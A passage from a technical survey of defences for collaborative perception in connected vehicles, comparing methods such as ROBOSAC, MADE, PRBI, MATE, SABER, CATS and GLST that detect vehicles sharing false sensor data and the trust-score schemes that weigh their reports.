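Let α be the share of attackers among the reporters. A group of s is clean with probability $(1-\alpha)^s$, so the number of draws needed to find a clean group with probability p is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\alpha)^s\right]} \right\rceil.$$

If a fifth of the reporters are hostile, a random group of five has a 33% chance of including none of them, and 12 random draws give a 99% chance of finding at least one such group.

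The formula treats each pick as independent, which is reasonable only for a large pool. If one of five reporters is hostile, there is only one clean group of four, and each draw has a one-in-five chance of finding it. The formula gives 9 draws for 99% certainty, but the receiver needs 21. Finding the clean group takes 5 draws on average, and if two of the five are hostile, finding the clean group of three takes 10. Hu and colleagues measured averages of 4.89 and 10.36 draws in comparisons with their own method, and a worst case of 46 draws with three attackers. Testing the five reporters one at a time would take five checks.

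ROBOSAC also requires α as an input. If α is unknown, it starts with the full group of reporters and tries smaller groups after each failure, which adds checks. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by repeated halving. The receiver splits the reporters into two groups, accepts any group that agrees with its own view and splits any group that doesn't. Finding one attacker among 100 reporters takes at most 14 checks. With five reporters the advantage mostly disappears, because the average rises from 4.79 checks with one attacker to 8 with four.

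### What counts as agreement

Sharing is useful only if honest reports change the receiver's result, so the check must accept those changes and reject hostile ones.

For object detection, CP-uniGuard tries to match each box the receiver detected on its own to a box in the joint result. The agreement score drops if a matched box has moved or has lower confidence, or if a box has no match. Extra boxes in the joint result don't affect the score, so A can reveal the approaching car and B can add a ghost in the same lane without lowering it, as long as the receiver's own boxes stay the same.

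The choice of threshold also matters. CP-Guard's tests used segmentation, in which the network labels every cell as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The mean IoU between predicted and true areas was 0.404 with honest sharing and 0.371 for the receiver alone. Under a PGD attack, it was 0.260 with the laxest threshold, which let the attacker in, and 0.393 with the best threshold. The strictest threshold gave 0.375, close to the receiver's own score, because the receiver had begun to reject honest reporters.

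CP-uniGuard adjusts the threshold while driving. It keeps the recent scores of groups that passed and of groups that failed, and moves the threshold towards a value between them. In tests, the threshold settled near 0.4 from any starting point. Hu and colleagues also state a theorem that limits rejections of honest groups to a chosen rate, such as 5%, but the proof contains an error. The rule takes the midpoint between the score that 95% of honest groups fall below and the score that 5% of hostile groups fall below. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 and hostile ones from 0 to 0.2, the threshold is 0.44 and the receiver rejects 23% of honest groups, although any threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 would separate the two kinds perfectly.

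### Testing each sender

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each sender separately and uses statistics to control false accusations. It measures how well a sender agrees with the receiver in two ways. A match loss compares detections, and a reconstruction loss uses a network that reproduces honest data well and unfamiliar data badly.

The receiver turns each measurement into a p-value by comparing it with scores on file from honest senders:

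$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest scores at least as bad}}{1 + \text{number of honest scores on file}}.$$

With 99 honest scores for comparison, a sender that scores worse than all of them gets p = 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, run at the 5% level, flags a sender if the smaller of its two p-values is at most 2.5% or if both are at most 5%, so one strong anomaly or two moderate ones are enough. The chance of flagging an honest sender is at most 5% if the two measurements are independent or tend to rise together, and at most 7.5% if they depend on each other in any other way.

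These limits apply to each sender in each frame. With five honest senders, independent errors and a 5% rate, the receiver would drop at least one honest sender in 23% of frames, possibly A. The calculation also assumes that the stored scores were collected in conditions similar to the current ones. A receiver calibrated in clear weather could flag honest senders in rain.

MADE, ROBOSAC and the halving search all rerun part of the detection pipeline for each check. In CP-uniGuard's tests, searching a group of five took 1.71 seconds with halving and 1.62 seconds with ROBOSAC, long enough for a LiDAR to complete about 16 sweeps. In CP-Guard+'s tests, ROBOSAC ran at about 21 frames per second, or 48 milliseconds per frame. The ROBOSAC figures differ widely even though the same team ran both sets of tests on the same model of graphics card, so it is safest to compare speeds only within one paper.

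An attacker can also slow down processing. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) made collaborative perception on a real vehicle testbed more than 90 times slower, at over 3 seconds per frame. A defence that tests suspicious messages by running the detector on them could suffer the same delay.

### Classifying the features themselves

CP-Guard+ checks each reporter without running the detector. It subtracts the reporter's aligned map from the receiver's own and passes the difference to a classifier, which labels it honest or hostile. Hu and colleagues generated 42,200 labelled examples from V2X-Sim, covering five kinds of attack, and trained the classifier on 80% of them. An extra training objective pulls honest examples into a tight cluster and pushes hostile ones away from it. The median speed was 70 frames per second, compared with 57 for MADE.

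When the attacker could change each number by up to 0.1, the classifier caught about 99% of PGD and C&W attacks but only 56% of random-noise attacks and of simpler, one-step attacks, which do less damage. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of maps from honest senders.

A classifier may miss attacks that were absent from its training data. With a change limit of 0.25, the classifier caught 93% of noise attacks when it had trained on them and 81% when it had not. It still caught every PGD attack without training on any, perhaps because its training data included the similar BIM attack. The low false-positive rate may not carry over to real sensors, because it was measured in the same simulated traffic that supplied the training examples.

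### Lowering a reporter's weight

Excluding a reporter is drastic if the evidence against it is weak. Many fusion networks already use a more gradual control called attention. At each cell, the network averages the reporters' features using weights that add up to 1. Because the weights depend on what each reporter sends, a false message can influence its own weight.

*From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention mechanism both for an attack, SOMBRA, and for a lightweight defence, LUCIA, which lowers the attention weights of suspicious features. If B's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a given false change in its features shifts the merged value by a tenth as much. The receiver also doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about B. But as with a mean, a large enough change still has an effect unless B's weight is zero or the receiver limits the size of the feature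 values.

### Checking movement over time

In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an attack that puts false detections mainly where the victim's own detector is least confident, and limits how much the output changes. The receiver can't easily tell these detections from honest help in a single frame, so their defence, also called GCP, looks at earlier frames too.

GCP first compares the receiver's own detections with the joint result. It weights each mismatch by the receiver's confidence at that spot, so a disagreement in clear view counts fully and one behind the truck hardly counts. It then traces objects back through the previous five frames if the receiver has little confidence in their boxes, including boxes that only the reporter supplies. A network trained on the movements of simulated vehicles reconstructs each path, and a large error suggests a false object. GCP adds a fixed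 penalty for boxes without a complete history. It combines these results into one score and applies the same statistical procedure as MADE.

Tao and colleagues tested two attackers who together sent false data in a quarter of all messages. Under their new attack, GCP's AP was 0.09 higher than ROBOSAC's and CP-Guard's and 0.13 higher than MADE's. Under the standard attacks, its lead was less than 0.01. In the abstract, they report larger gains, of up to 34.69%, for more intense versions of the new attack.

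They also tested a simple alternative in which vehicles share object lists and vote on each box. Under the new attack, it scored within 0.06 of GCP and did better than the three other feature defences. It was also competitive under the standard attacks.

The history check should catch a ghost that flickers or jumps, but a ghost that moves like a real car can pass it. The check can also penalize an honest reporter. When the approaching car first comes into A's view, the car has no history, so the check penalizes A just as its warning becomes useful.

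### Using earlier frames as the reference

ROBOSAC, MADE, GCP and the CP-Guard methods all depend on the receiver's own sensors. Hu and colleagues concede that if something blocks those sensors, CP-uniGuard may reject honest reporters. PRBI, by Yu and colleagues, treats even the receiver as untrusted and instead compares each frame with an earlier good one.

The similarity, which is the share of distinct boxes that match between the two frames, is about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. When it falls below 0.35, the receiver starts to look for attackers:

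1. It splits the n vehicles, including itself, into two groups. One contains the ⌊m⌋ most suspicious vehicles, where m is the current estimate of the number of attackers, rounded down. The other contains the rest.
2. It runs detection on each group's features and compares each result with the reference.
3. If a group's similarity is above 0.35, every vehicle in it earns a pass. After N rounds, the share of passes is $\eta = \sum_j \beta_j/(nN)$, where $\beta_j$ is the number of passes vehicle j has earned.
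4. The receiver updates its estimate to $m = \log_2(1/\eta)$ and recalculates the probability that each vehicle is honest.
5. Until m settles, the receiver merges only the features of vehicles with at least one pass, and the result becomes the next reference.

The probability for vehicle j in step 4 comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P_j \leftarrow \frac{F_{-j}}{F}\left(0.35\,P_j + 0.65\,\frac{\beta_j}{N}\right).$$

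Here F is the share of failed checks across all vehicles, and $F_{-j}$ is that share with vehicle j excluded. The probability starts at zero, so it stays at zero for a vehicle that has never passed a check.

The formula for m assumes random groups, but the groups in step 1 depend on m. The method therefore steers η towards $2^{-k}$, where k is the true number of attackers. If ⌊m⌋ is less than k, the larger group contains at least one attacker. When both groups fail, η falls and m rises. Once ⌊m⌋ reaches k and the passes have singled out the attackers, the larger group contains none and passes, so η rises and m falls. Yu and colleagues prove that m converges to k if the receiver rounds m down. Rounding up makes m settle near k − 1.

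With five vehicles, m settled after two to four frames. It took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds at ten frames per second) with 20. With 8 attackers among 20 vehicles, the target for η is 1/256. A single round in which the 12 honest vehicles pass would keep η above this target until about 154 rounds had gone by. During this time, the receiver still has some protection because it merges only features from vehicles with a pass, but it has to keep running the extra checks.

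Across tests with one to four attackers among five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 extra checks per frame on average, against 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for the halving search. The first frame of an attack can take up to eight checks, because both groups may contain attackers, so the receiver must keep splitting them until one passes. PRBI identified every attacker, but with two attackers it also wrongly excluded honest vehicles at a rate of 6%, because the estimate sometimes settled too early.

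Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that PRBI restores precision to 79.4–86.9% of its pre-attack level, but their results show that these figures are the share of the lost AP that PRBI recovered. Under PGD, for example, AP fell from 0.81 to 0.17, and PRBI raised it to 0.69. The receiver alone scored 0.56. Some loss is unavoidable because excluding two vehicles also removes what they could see.

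### Does PRBI need no trusted vehicle?

PRBI needs a correct first frame, though it doesn't require the receiver or any other particular vehicle to be honest. A car that joins a group already under attack has no such frame. It could start with only its own sensor data, but it would then be trusting its own sensors, as the other methods do. Errors can also enter later, because PRBI uses each accepted result to help judge the next.

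The threshold allows large errors. In a scene with 20 cars where ordinary movement leaves the similarity at 0.8, the receiver could gain 28 ghosts or lose about 11 real cars in one frame before the similarity fell below 0.35. Yu and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 also identified every attacker in their tests, but it would still let in 13 ghosts in this scene. They argue that missing an attack is tolerable if the similarity stays high, because the attack has not significantly affected perception. That is reasonable for average precision over a whole scene, but at the left turn, removing one car is enough to cause a crash.

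PRBI also assumes that all the attackers send false features in the same frames. In tests, it still found all the attackers when attacks came only every few frames. But a hostile car that behaves honestly while another attacks can earn a pass, which ends its automatic exclusion. In the published pseudocode, the checks stop permanently once m settles, so a car that joins or turns hostile later is never checked, and an honest car wrongly excluded stays excluded.

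### Comparing the results

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same dataset. The table gives AP on V2X-Sim from three sets of tests. The CP-Guard+ tests used one attacker with a change limit of 0.25, the CP-uniGuard tests used PGD with a change limit of 0.1, and the PRBI tests used two attackers among five vehicles. The CP-Guard+ and PRBI figures are averages over PGD, C&W and BIM.

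| | CP-Guard+ tests | CP-uniGuard tests | PRBI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Receiver alone | – | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| MADE | 0.65 | – | – |
| Halving search | – | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| CP-Guard+ | 0.72 | – | – |
| PRBI | – | – | 0.70 |

ROBOSAC's score ranges from 0.62 to 0.78, so a difference of 0.08 between methods in different columns means little. In each column, the team that ran the tests also designed the highest-scoring method. The ranking can also change with the attack. When Hu and colleagues raised the change limit to 0.5 and used C&W, MADE scored 0.65 and CP-Guard+ scored 0.61.

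There is less evidence from real roads. On DAIR-V2X, which combines recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, CP-uniGuard scored 0.58 under a PGD attack and ROBOSAC scored 0.42, compared with 0.59 with no attack. The comparison doesn't include a score for the receiver alone, so it doesn't show how much of CP-uniGuard's result comes from sharing and how much from ignoring the attacker.

Defences may also score well because the attacks used to test them are easy to detect. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing attacks change the shared data indiscriminately and produce many false boxes, which agreement checks readily catch. One well-placed false object barely changes AP, so a defence can miss it and still score well.

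### What each method trusts

Every method needs something that it accepts without testing, an anchor against which it judges the reports.

| Method | Anchor of trust | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, CP-Guard, CP-uniGuard | The receiver's own detections | Faulty sensors, or lies about places that the receiver can't see |
| MADE | The receiver's own view and a file of honest scores | Conditions unlike those on file |
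| CP-Guard+ | The receiver's own feature map and labelled examples of attacks | New kinds of attack |
| GCP | The receiver's own detections and learned patterns of movement | A ghost that moves like a real car |
| PRBI | The first frame, then each accepted frame | A false start, or a change too small to lower the similarity |

Ordinary attention fusion also relies on the receiver's view, because the network sets the weights by comparing each reporter's features with the receiver's. LUCIA adjusts these weights.

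At the left turn, the receiver can't see the hidden lane, so comparing the shared features with its own can't show whether a car is there. A and B can both pass this check even if A's features show an empty lane and B's show a car.

The receiver could expose this conflict by running the detector once with A's features and once with B's, then comparing the results. A newer method that Hu and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey also compares reporters in pairs. It learns how consistent their observations are and gives less weight to those that seem hostile. But to tell whether A or B is wrong, the receiver needs a third observer or a record of each one's past reliability.

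## Keeping a trust score for each reporter

A record of past reports shows the receiver how often A and B have each been wrong, and for how long. Duration matters because honest errors are mostly brief, while a lie usually has to last to do harm.

Liu and colleagues measured the honest errors of single cars in OPV2V, a simulated dataset of traffic scenes with several connected cars. Most of the wrong boxes were more than 50 metres from the observing car, and most errors were short-lived. Brief lies do little harm because tracking software bridges short gaps in detection. One tracker, running at 30 frames per second, drops an established object only after 60 missed detections in a row, or two seconds. When Liu and colleagues continuously removed the oncoming car from the victim's view in a simulated left turn like the one here, the two cars collided.

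An honest car with a misaligned LiDAR repeats its error on every trip, so a trust score will lower the car's influence as it would a liar's. This is reasonable because the car's reports are unreliable whatever the cause.

### The Beta trust score

The most common score comes from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, rate a participant from two counts, the good reports r and the bad reports s. For a connected car, r can be the number of times its reports agreed with other evidence, and s the number of times they contradicted it. The score is

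$$T = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

A stranger scores 0.5, and a car with seven agreements and one contradiction scores 0.8. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, which shows how probable each level of reliability between 0 and 1 is, given the counts. The narrower the distribution, the more certain the score. A car with 50 agreements and 50 contradictions also scores 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.05, against 0.29 for a stranger.

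A car's behaviour can change, so recent evidence should count for more. Before adding each new report, the receiver multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and B has r = 8 and s = 1, for a score of 0.82. B then reports a car where other observers see an empty road. The new counts are r = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and s = 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9, and the score falls to 8.2/11.1, or 0.74.

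Jøsang and Ismail give the example of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score is still 0.5 at the end. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad reports and ends at 0.14. But the score can then never rise above 0.92, however long the car behaves well, because old agreements keep fading.

The formula also treats every report as independent evidence, but successive frames are not independent. A car that reports a parked van correctly in one frame will almost certainly do so in the next. Twenty frames of agreement about the van raise a new reporter's score from 0.5 to 0.95, although they provide little more evidence than one frame.

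### Using the score, and scoring strangers

The receiver can exclude a reporter whose score is below a threshold. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists a scheme in which a vehicle accepts a message only if the sender's time-decaying reputation is high enough. The receiver can instead reduce a reporter's influence as its score falls. Trackers typically move an object's estimated position part of the way towards each new measurement. If the usual step is 40% and a report puts the approaching car 10 metres from the current estimate, the estimate moves 4 metres. Multiplying the step by the reporter's score reduces this to 3.2 metres at a score of 0.8 and to 0.4 metres at 0.1.

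Cars often meet too briefly to build a useful record. Two cars driving towards each other at 15 metres per second are within 30 metres for only two seconds. A pseudonym change also erases a car's record, unless the receiver can link the old name to the new one.

Su and colleagues therefore make newcomers earn trust slowly. One of the two factors in their score is $0.5^{5/n}$ after n messages, which is 0.03 for the first message, 0.5 for the fifth and 0.71 for the tenth. This limits a newcomer attack, in which a car takes a new identity to escape a bad record. In their simulation, where cars sent one message per second, the attacker's score rose more slowly than a known car's but still became fairly high. The rule also lowers the scores of honest newcomers. If A reached the junction two seconds ago and has sent only two messages, this factor is 0.18 when the receiver needs its warning.

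### MATE: scoring reporters and objects together

To count agreements, the receiver needs something to compare reports with. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), a trusted central computer serves all the vehicles and roadside sensors around a junction. It keeps a Beta distribution for every reporter and another for every tracked object, and uses each to update the other, without assuming that any car's own view is correct.

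Each reporter sends its position, its list of tracked objects and its field of view. It works out the field of view from its own LiDAR data by taking the farthest return in each direction, so the area behind a truck doesn't count as visible. In every frame, MATE does the following:

1. **Let old scores fade.** Without new evidence, a score should become less certain. Hallyburton and Pajic offer three ways to do this. The distribution can drift back to its starting point, its mean can drift towards 0.5, or its spread can change towards a set value while the mean stays the same.
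2. **Match the objects.** The computer merges the reporters' lists into one list of tracked objects, then checks which of these each reporter listed and which it should have seen.
3. **Score the objects.** Each reporter that lists an object adds its own trust score to the object's α. Each reporter that should have seen the object but didn't list it adds its score to β.
4. **Score the reporters.** A reporter that lists an object receives evidence equal to the object's score. One that should have seen it and didn't receives one minus that score. Evidence from objects with uncertain scores counts for less.

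Suppose B, with a score of 0.6, invents a car in a place that A and a roadside unit can both see, each with a score of 0.8. The invented car starts with α = β = 1. B's report raises α to 1.6, and A and the roadside unit, which don't report the car, raise β to 2.6, so the car's score is 1.6/4.2, or 0.38. B then receives evidence of 0.38 and A receives 0.62. If B's score of 0.6 came from α = 6 and β = 4, it falls to 0.58.

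A's evidence of 0.62 is lower than its score of 0.8, so A's score also falls, to 0.78 if the 0.8 came from α = 8 and β = 2. An unresolved dispute therefore lowers everyone's score a little at first. As the ghost's score falls over the next few frames, A's evidence rises and B's falls.

Hallyburton and Pajic also want trust to be slow to gain and quick to lose, so they multiply the negative part of any clearly bad evidence. With a multiplier of 3, B would fall to 0.52 instead of 0.58. They give newcomers a wide starting distribution and suggest giving well-protected reporters a high, narrow one. This could let a trusted minority outweigh a larger number of unknown reporters, but the result then depends on having chosen the right reporters to trust.

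The computer weights each reporter's position measurements by that reporter's score, as in the tracking example above. It flags objects with low scores but keeps tracking them, because they still provide evidence about the reporters.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at junctions in the CARLA simulator with four reporters. They measured errors with OSPA, which combines position errors with a penalty for missing or extra objects. When one reporter invented stationary objects, MATE removed 94% of the error that the attack had added. When two reporters invented objects that wandered at random, it removed 76%. When one reporter hid two real objects, the combined picture barely changed because the other reporters could see them. The attacker's trust score still fell quickly.

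MATE could stop two attackers out of four partly because wandering ghosts don't support one another. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could make the same ghost look well supported. They also didn't test false fields of view, and MATE can't judge an object that only one reporter can see.

### How true reports hide a false one

MATE keeps one score for each reporter, based on all the objects it reports. A careful attacker can exploit this by lying about a single object. Suppose B reports 20 objects correctly and one falsely for 30 frames. That gives it 600 agreements and 30 contradictions. Without forgetting, its pooled score is

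$$\frac{600+1}{600+30+2} = \frac{601}{632} \approx 0.95.$$

A score based only on the false object would be (0 + 1)/(0 + 30 + 2) = 1/32, or about 0.03. Liu and colleagues call this effect evidence dilution.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because agreements and contradictions grow in proportion, and the pooled score is still 0.95 after 300 frames. Forgetting with a factor of 0.9 shrinks both counts alike, so the score settles at about the same value. An honest car whose detector is wrong about one object in 21 would get the same score.

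Heavier penalties for contradictions help a little, but they also flag more honest cars, because honest cars make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues multiplied MATE's usual penalty by four. In tests with one ghost object, the share of attackers flagged rose from 11% to 36%, while the share of honest reporters flagged rose from 10% to 32%.

Keeping a separate score for every object would expose B, but it would also lead to many more accusations against honest cars. A car that misses one distant cyclist for five frames in a row would score 1/7, or 0.14, on that object. The receiver needs separate scores only where it has reason to suspect a lie.

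### SABER: separate scores for suspicious reports

Liu and colleagues' method, SABER (October 2026), chooses these cases by looking for contradictions that persist. It has the following steps:

1. **Keep a broad score.** SABER gives each reporter a score with MATE's method.
2. **Screen for persistent contradictions.** For each reporter and each object near at least one reporter, it keeps a running total. The total rises when the reporter omits an object it should have seen or lists one that nothing else supports. Otherwise it falls, though never below zero. This is a cumulative-sum test, a standard way of detecting a lasting change.
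3. **Build a reference without the suspect.** If the total reaches a threshold, SABER estimates how likely the object is to exist from the other reporters' evidence. The suspect's reports don't affect this estimate, or the trust scores that weight the other reporters' evidence.
4. **Score the suspect on this object alone.** The separate Beta score starts at the reporter's broad score and changes with each new frame. SABER also adds the contradictions it recorded during screening, with less weight for older ones.
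5. **Take the minimum.** The reporter's final trust is the lowest of its broad score and its separate scores. SABER flags the reporter if this is below 0.1.

The separate score ends when the reporter has consistently agreed with the others about the object again.

The size of each change in the running total depends on the probability $p_0$ that an honest reporter contradicts the others and the probability $p_1$ that an attacker does. A contradiction adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, and an agreement adds $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$, which is negative. With $p_0$ = 0.05 and $p_1$ = 0.5, a contradiction adds 2.3 and an agreement subtracts 0.64. Four contradictions in a row then reach a threshold of 9, while four correct frames cancel an isolated error. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that only a chosen share of attack-free recordings triggers the closer check.

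In step 4, let q be the reference estimate of the probability that the object exists. A reporter that lists the object receives evidence q, and one that omits it receives 1 − q. The weight of this evidence is proportional to |2q − 1|. If the other reporters are evenly split, q is 0.5 and the evidence has no weight. If they are nearly sure that the lane is empty, with q = 0.05, B receives evidence of 0.05 for its ghost, at 90% of the maximum weight.

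Detection depends heavily on leaving the suspect's own reports out of the reference. When Liu and colleagues included them, the share of attackers flagged in object sharing fell from 90% to 6% for removed objects and from 100% to zero for ghosts. Replacing the separate scores with one pooled score reduced the original shares to 69% and 75%. When they adjusted the thresholds so that each version flagged at least 90% of attackers, the full method still flagged the fewest honest reporters.

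### SABER compared with MATE

Liu and colleagues used 688 cases from OPV2V scenes with three to five reporters. In each case, one reporter was honest for ten frames and then lied for ten. When reporters share features, SABER runs the detector on each reporter's features separately to get a list of objects from each. The table shows the results for lies about a single object. Zhang and colleagues designed the feature attacks.

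| Sharing and attack | Attackers flagged (MATE / SABER) | Honest reporters flagged (MATE / SABER) | ROC-AUC (MATE / SABER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, removal | 97% / 90% | 14.5% / 3.5% | 0.939 / 0.984 |
| Object, ghost | 11% / 100% | 10.1% / 5.6% | 0.531 / 0.958 |
| Feature, removal | 95% / 86% | 26.0% / 1.3% | 0.872 / 0.963 |
| Feature, ghost | 34% / 88% | 20.7% / 1.4% | 0.629 / 0.966 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker has a lower trust score than a randomly chosen honest reporter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SABER's largest gains in ROC-AUC over MATE were in the two ghost tests, 0.427 with object sharing and 0.337 with feature sharing. MATE does poorly on ghosts because a new false object has no history, and the attacker's own reports raise its score.

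SABER also did better than the two feature defences in the comparison, except against SOMBRA, an attack that LUCIA's own designers built. LUCIA beat SABER there because SOMBRA changes the whole feature map and leaves a more obvious trace. ROBOSAC, which compares whole sets of boxes, rejected fewer than 6% of attackers in these tests.

The setup favoured methods that rely on other observers, because Liu and colleagues placed every ghost where at least two honest reporters could see it. They also reset the trust scores for each 30-frame recording, so the tests don't show what happens to honest cars over a whole journey. With object sharing, the proportion of honest reporters flagged in the ghost tests rose from 5.6% to 7.5% when the attack lasted 20 frames instead of 10.

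Short lies often go undetected. With object sharing, SABER flagged 1% of attackers who showed a ghost for five frames, 27% of those who did so for seven, and all who did so for ten. Hiding a car for half a second may not be long enough to cause a crash, but a ghost right in front of a moving car could trigger hard braking in that time. An attacker could also switch targets before enough evidence builds up about any one of them.

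The tests had a single attacker and didn't include reporters that falsely claim they couldn't see. B could leave out the approaching car this way and keep a high score, because its report wouldn't contradict the others.

### Earning trust before lying

An attacker can also build up a good record and then use it to deceive others. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

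Unless old reports lose weight over time, a car with a good record can lie for a long time before its score drops much. A car with 600 agreements needs more than 600 contradictions to fall below 0.5, or about a minute of lying at ten frames per second. SABER carries over only the broad score to the separate one, not the number of reports behind it, so the amount of new evidence needed to lower an attacker's separate score doesn't depend on how long it was honest.

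Forgetting lets an attacker recover its score by alternating between honest and false reports, which is known as an on-off attack. Suppose the forgetting factor is 0.9 and a car lies in five frames out of every 50. Its score drops from about 0.91 to 0.57 during each burst of lies, and the next 45 honest frames restore it. The car lies for half a second in every five seconds, and its score never falls below 0.5.

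Forgetting contradictions more slowly than agreements makes this harder. If agreements fade by a factor of 0.9 per frame and contradictions by 0.99, the same car scores 0.54 after the first burst and 0.44 after the second. But an honest car also takes longer to regain trust after a run of errors. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) examines this problem in wireless sensor networks. It identifies weaknesses in existing rules for regaining trust and proposes one meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks.

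A perfect record does not guarantee that the next report is true. If B's first lie is about the hidden lane, the receiver will give it full weight.

### CATS: reputation with a majority check

*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines a long-term reputation with an immediate comparison between reports. Vehicles check the reports they receive against their own sensors. They send a central authority an upvote if the data match, a downvote if the data are clearly wrong and nothing if they can't tell. The authority knows which pseudonyms belong to which car, so a new pseudonym doesn't erase a bad record. It also puts each car's trust status in its certificates, so a receiver can judge an unfamiliar car from its first message.

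A car can be in one of three states:

- **Trusted:** other cars use its data, and it can vote.
- **Untrusted:** other cars check its data but don't act on them, so it can regain its reputation. It can't vote.
- **Banned:** the authority has revoked its certificates.

A fall in reputation makes a car untrusted at once, but a ban takes more evidence. The authority divides time into windows, which lasted 20 seconds in the tests. A downvote in one window gives the car a yellow flag, and another in a later window, while the flag is still active, leads to a ban. The owner can have the car inspected, or wait out the ban and let the car rebuild its reputation. Each further ban lasts longer unless an inspection has cleared the record. Limits on how often a car can vote make it harder for attackers to vote honest cars out.

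The flags work against on-off attackers because good behaviour doesn't remove a flag. In one simulated case, a car stopped lying, recovered some of its reputation and attacked again about a minute later. It still had a yellow flag from the first attack, so the next downvote banned it.

Reputation takes time to change, so a receiver also compares reports from trusted cars that can see the same place and rejects the minority version. In simulated Boston traffic, Asavisanu and colleagues found that the majority check alone let through about 0.37% to 0.39% of bad messages. Using both reputation and the majority check let through at most 0.0023%, even when a fifth of the cars were misbehaving. In another set of runs, removing the majority check and relying on reputation let through up to 2.6 times as many bad messages.

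The main tests simulated 700 seconds of rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 connected vehicles on average. Up to 20% of the vehicles had faulty sensors or switched between sending good and bad data. On average, CATS let through about 1/230 as many bad messages as the next-best method, which used reputation only, but it blocked about four times as many good messages as the alternatives. It banned a misbehaving car in less than 58 seconds on average, but a left turn takes much less than 58 seconds.

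The majority check needs at least three cars that can see the same objects. With fewer, CATS relies on reputation alone. Asavisanu and colleagues calculate that accepting data from a single trusted neighbour has a less than 2 in 100 million chance of causing a wrong driving decision. They base this on the failure rates of sensors, software and GPS, and leave out malicious cars for lack of data. At the left turn, only A and B can see the hidden lane. If both are in the trusted state and they disagree, the receiver can't use the majority check or their certificates to tell which report is false, so it should wait.

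## When agreement among reporters misleads

When A and B disagree about the hidden lane, a third observer can usually settle it, and most of the defences described so far depend on having one. They treat the reporter that contradicts the others as the likely liar. They can wrongly blame an honest reporter when the others are colluding, when the others have all made the same mistake, or when the reporter that disagrees is the only car with a clear view. An attacker that understands the rule can also keep its lies too small to count as disagreement, or make an honest car appear to contradict the others.

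### Attackers who support one another

Some defences for shared features, including LUCIA, assign more trust to cars whose feature maps are closer to everyone else's. Suppose five cars share maps. Two honest maps are 0.2 apart, as are two hostile maps, but an honest map and a hostile one are 1 apart. If there is one attacker, its map is on average 1 away from the other four, while each honest map is 0.4 away, so the attacker stands out. If there are three attackers, each hostile map is on average 0.6 away from the others and each honest map is 0.8 away, so the defence assigns more trust to the attackers.

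He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, call this a pseudo-consensus. Their defence, Global-Local Structural Trust, adds two further checks to the comparison between cars:

1. **Global check.** The receiver shrinks each map and measures its average distance from all the others, as in the example. It always gives its own map the best score.
2. **Local check.** It picks out places where its own features are strong but its detector is unsure. At three levels of detail, it measures how far each car's features there lie from a reference. In a group of up to three vehicles, the reference is the receiver's own map. In a larger group, it is an average of all the maps, weighted by the global scores.
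3. **Structural check.** It compares the overall pattern of each car's features in those places with the pattern in its own map.

The final trust score is

$$T = 0.3\,T_{\text{global}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{local}} + 0.2\,T_{\text{structure}},$$

and the receiver scales each car's attention weight by it. He and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them so that one unstable low score does not silence an honest car.

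The GLST evaluation used OPV2V and the Pretend Benign attack, which lowers accuracy without producing many obvious false boxes. The table gives AP@0.3, where a detection is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.3.

| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
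| GLST | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

LUCIA did best against one attacker, but its performance collapsed against two. With two attackers, its average trust score was 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for attackers, which is too close to tell them apart. GLST's averages were 0.32 for honest cars and 0.02 for attackers. ROBOSAC's scores are harder to interpret because it did much better against two attackers than against one.

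OPV2V scenes contain at most seven cars, so four attackers leave at most two honest reporters besides the receiver. GLST's 0.69 therefore can't come from an honest majority. It depends on the receiver's own features, which GLST treats as trustworthy and uses to choose which locations to examine. He and colleagues don't report the receiver's score without sharing, so it is unclear how much sharing contributes to the 0.69. The local and structural checks also skip places where the receiver's features are weak, which probably include the lane behind the truck.

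He et al. present GLST as a defence against coordinated attackers, but each attacker in their threat model computes its false features independently, so the results don't cover true collusion. Colluders who sent nearly identical features would raise one another's global scores and shift the local check's reference towards their own features. The structural check would still compare those features with the receiver's own map, but it has only a fifth of the weight.

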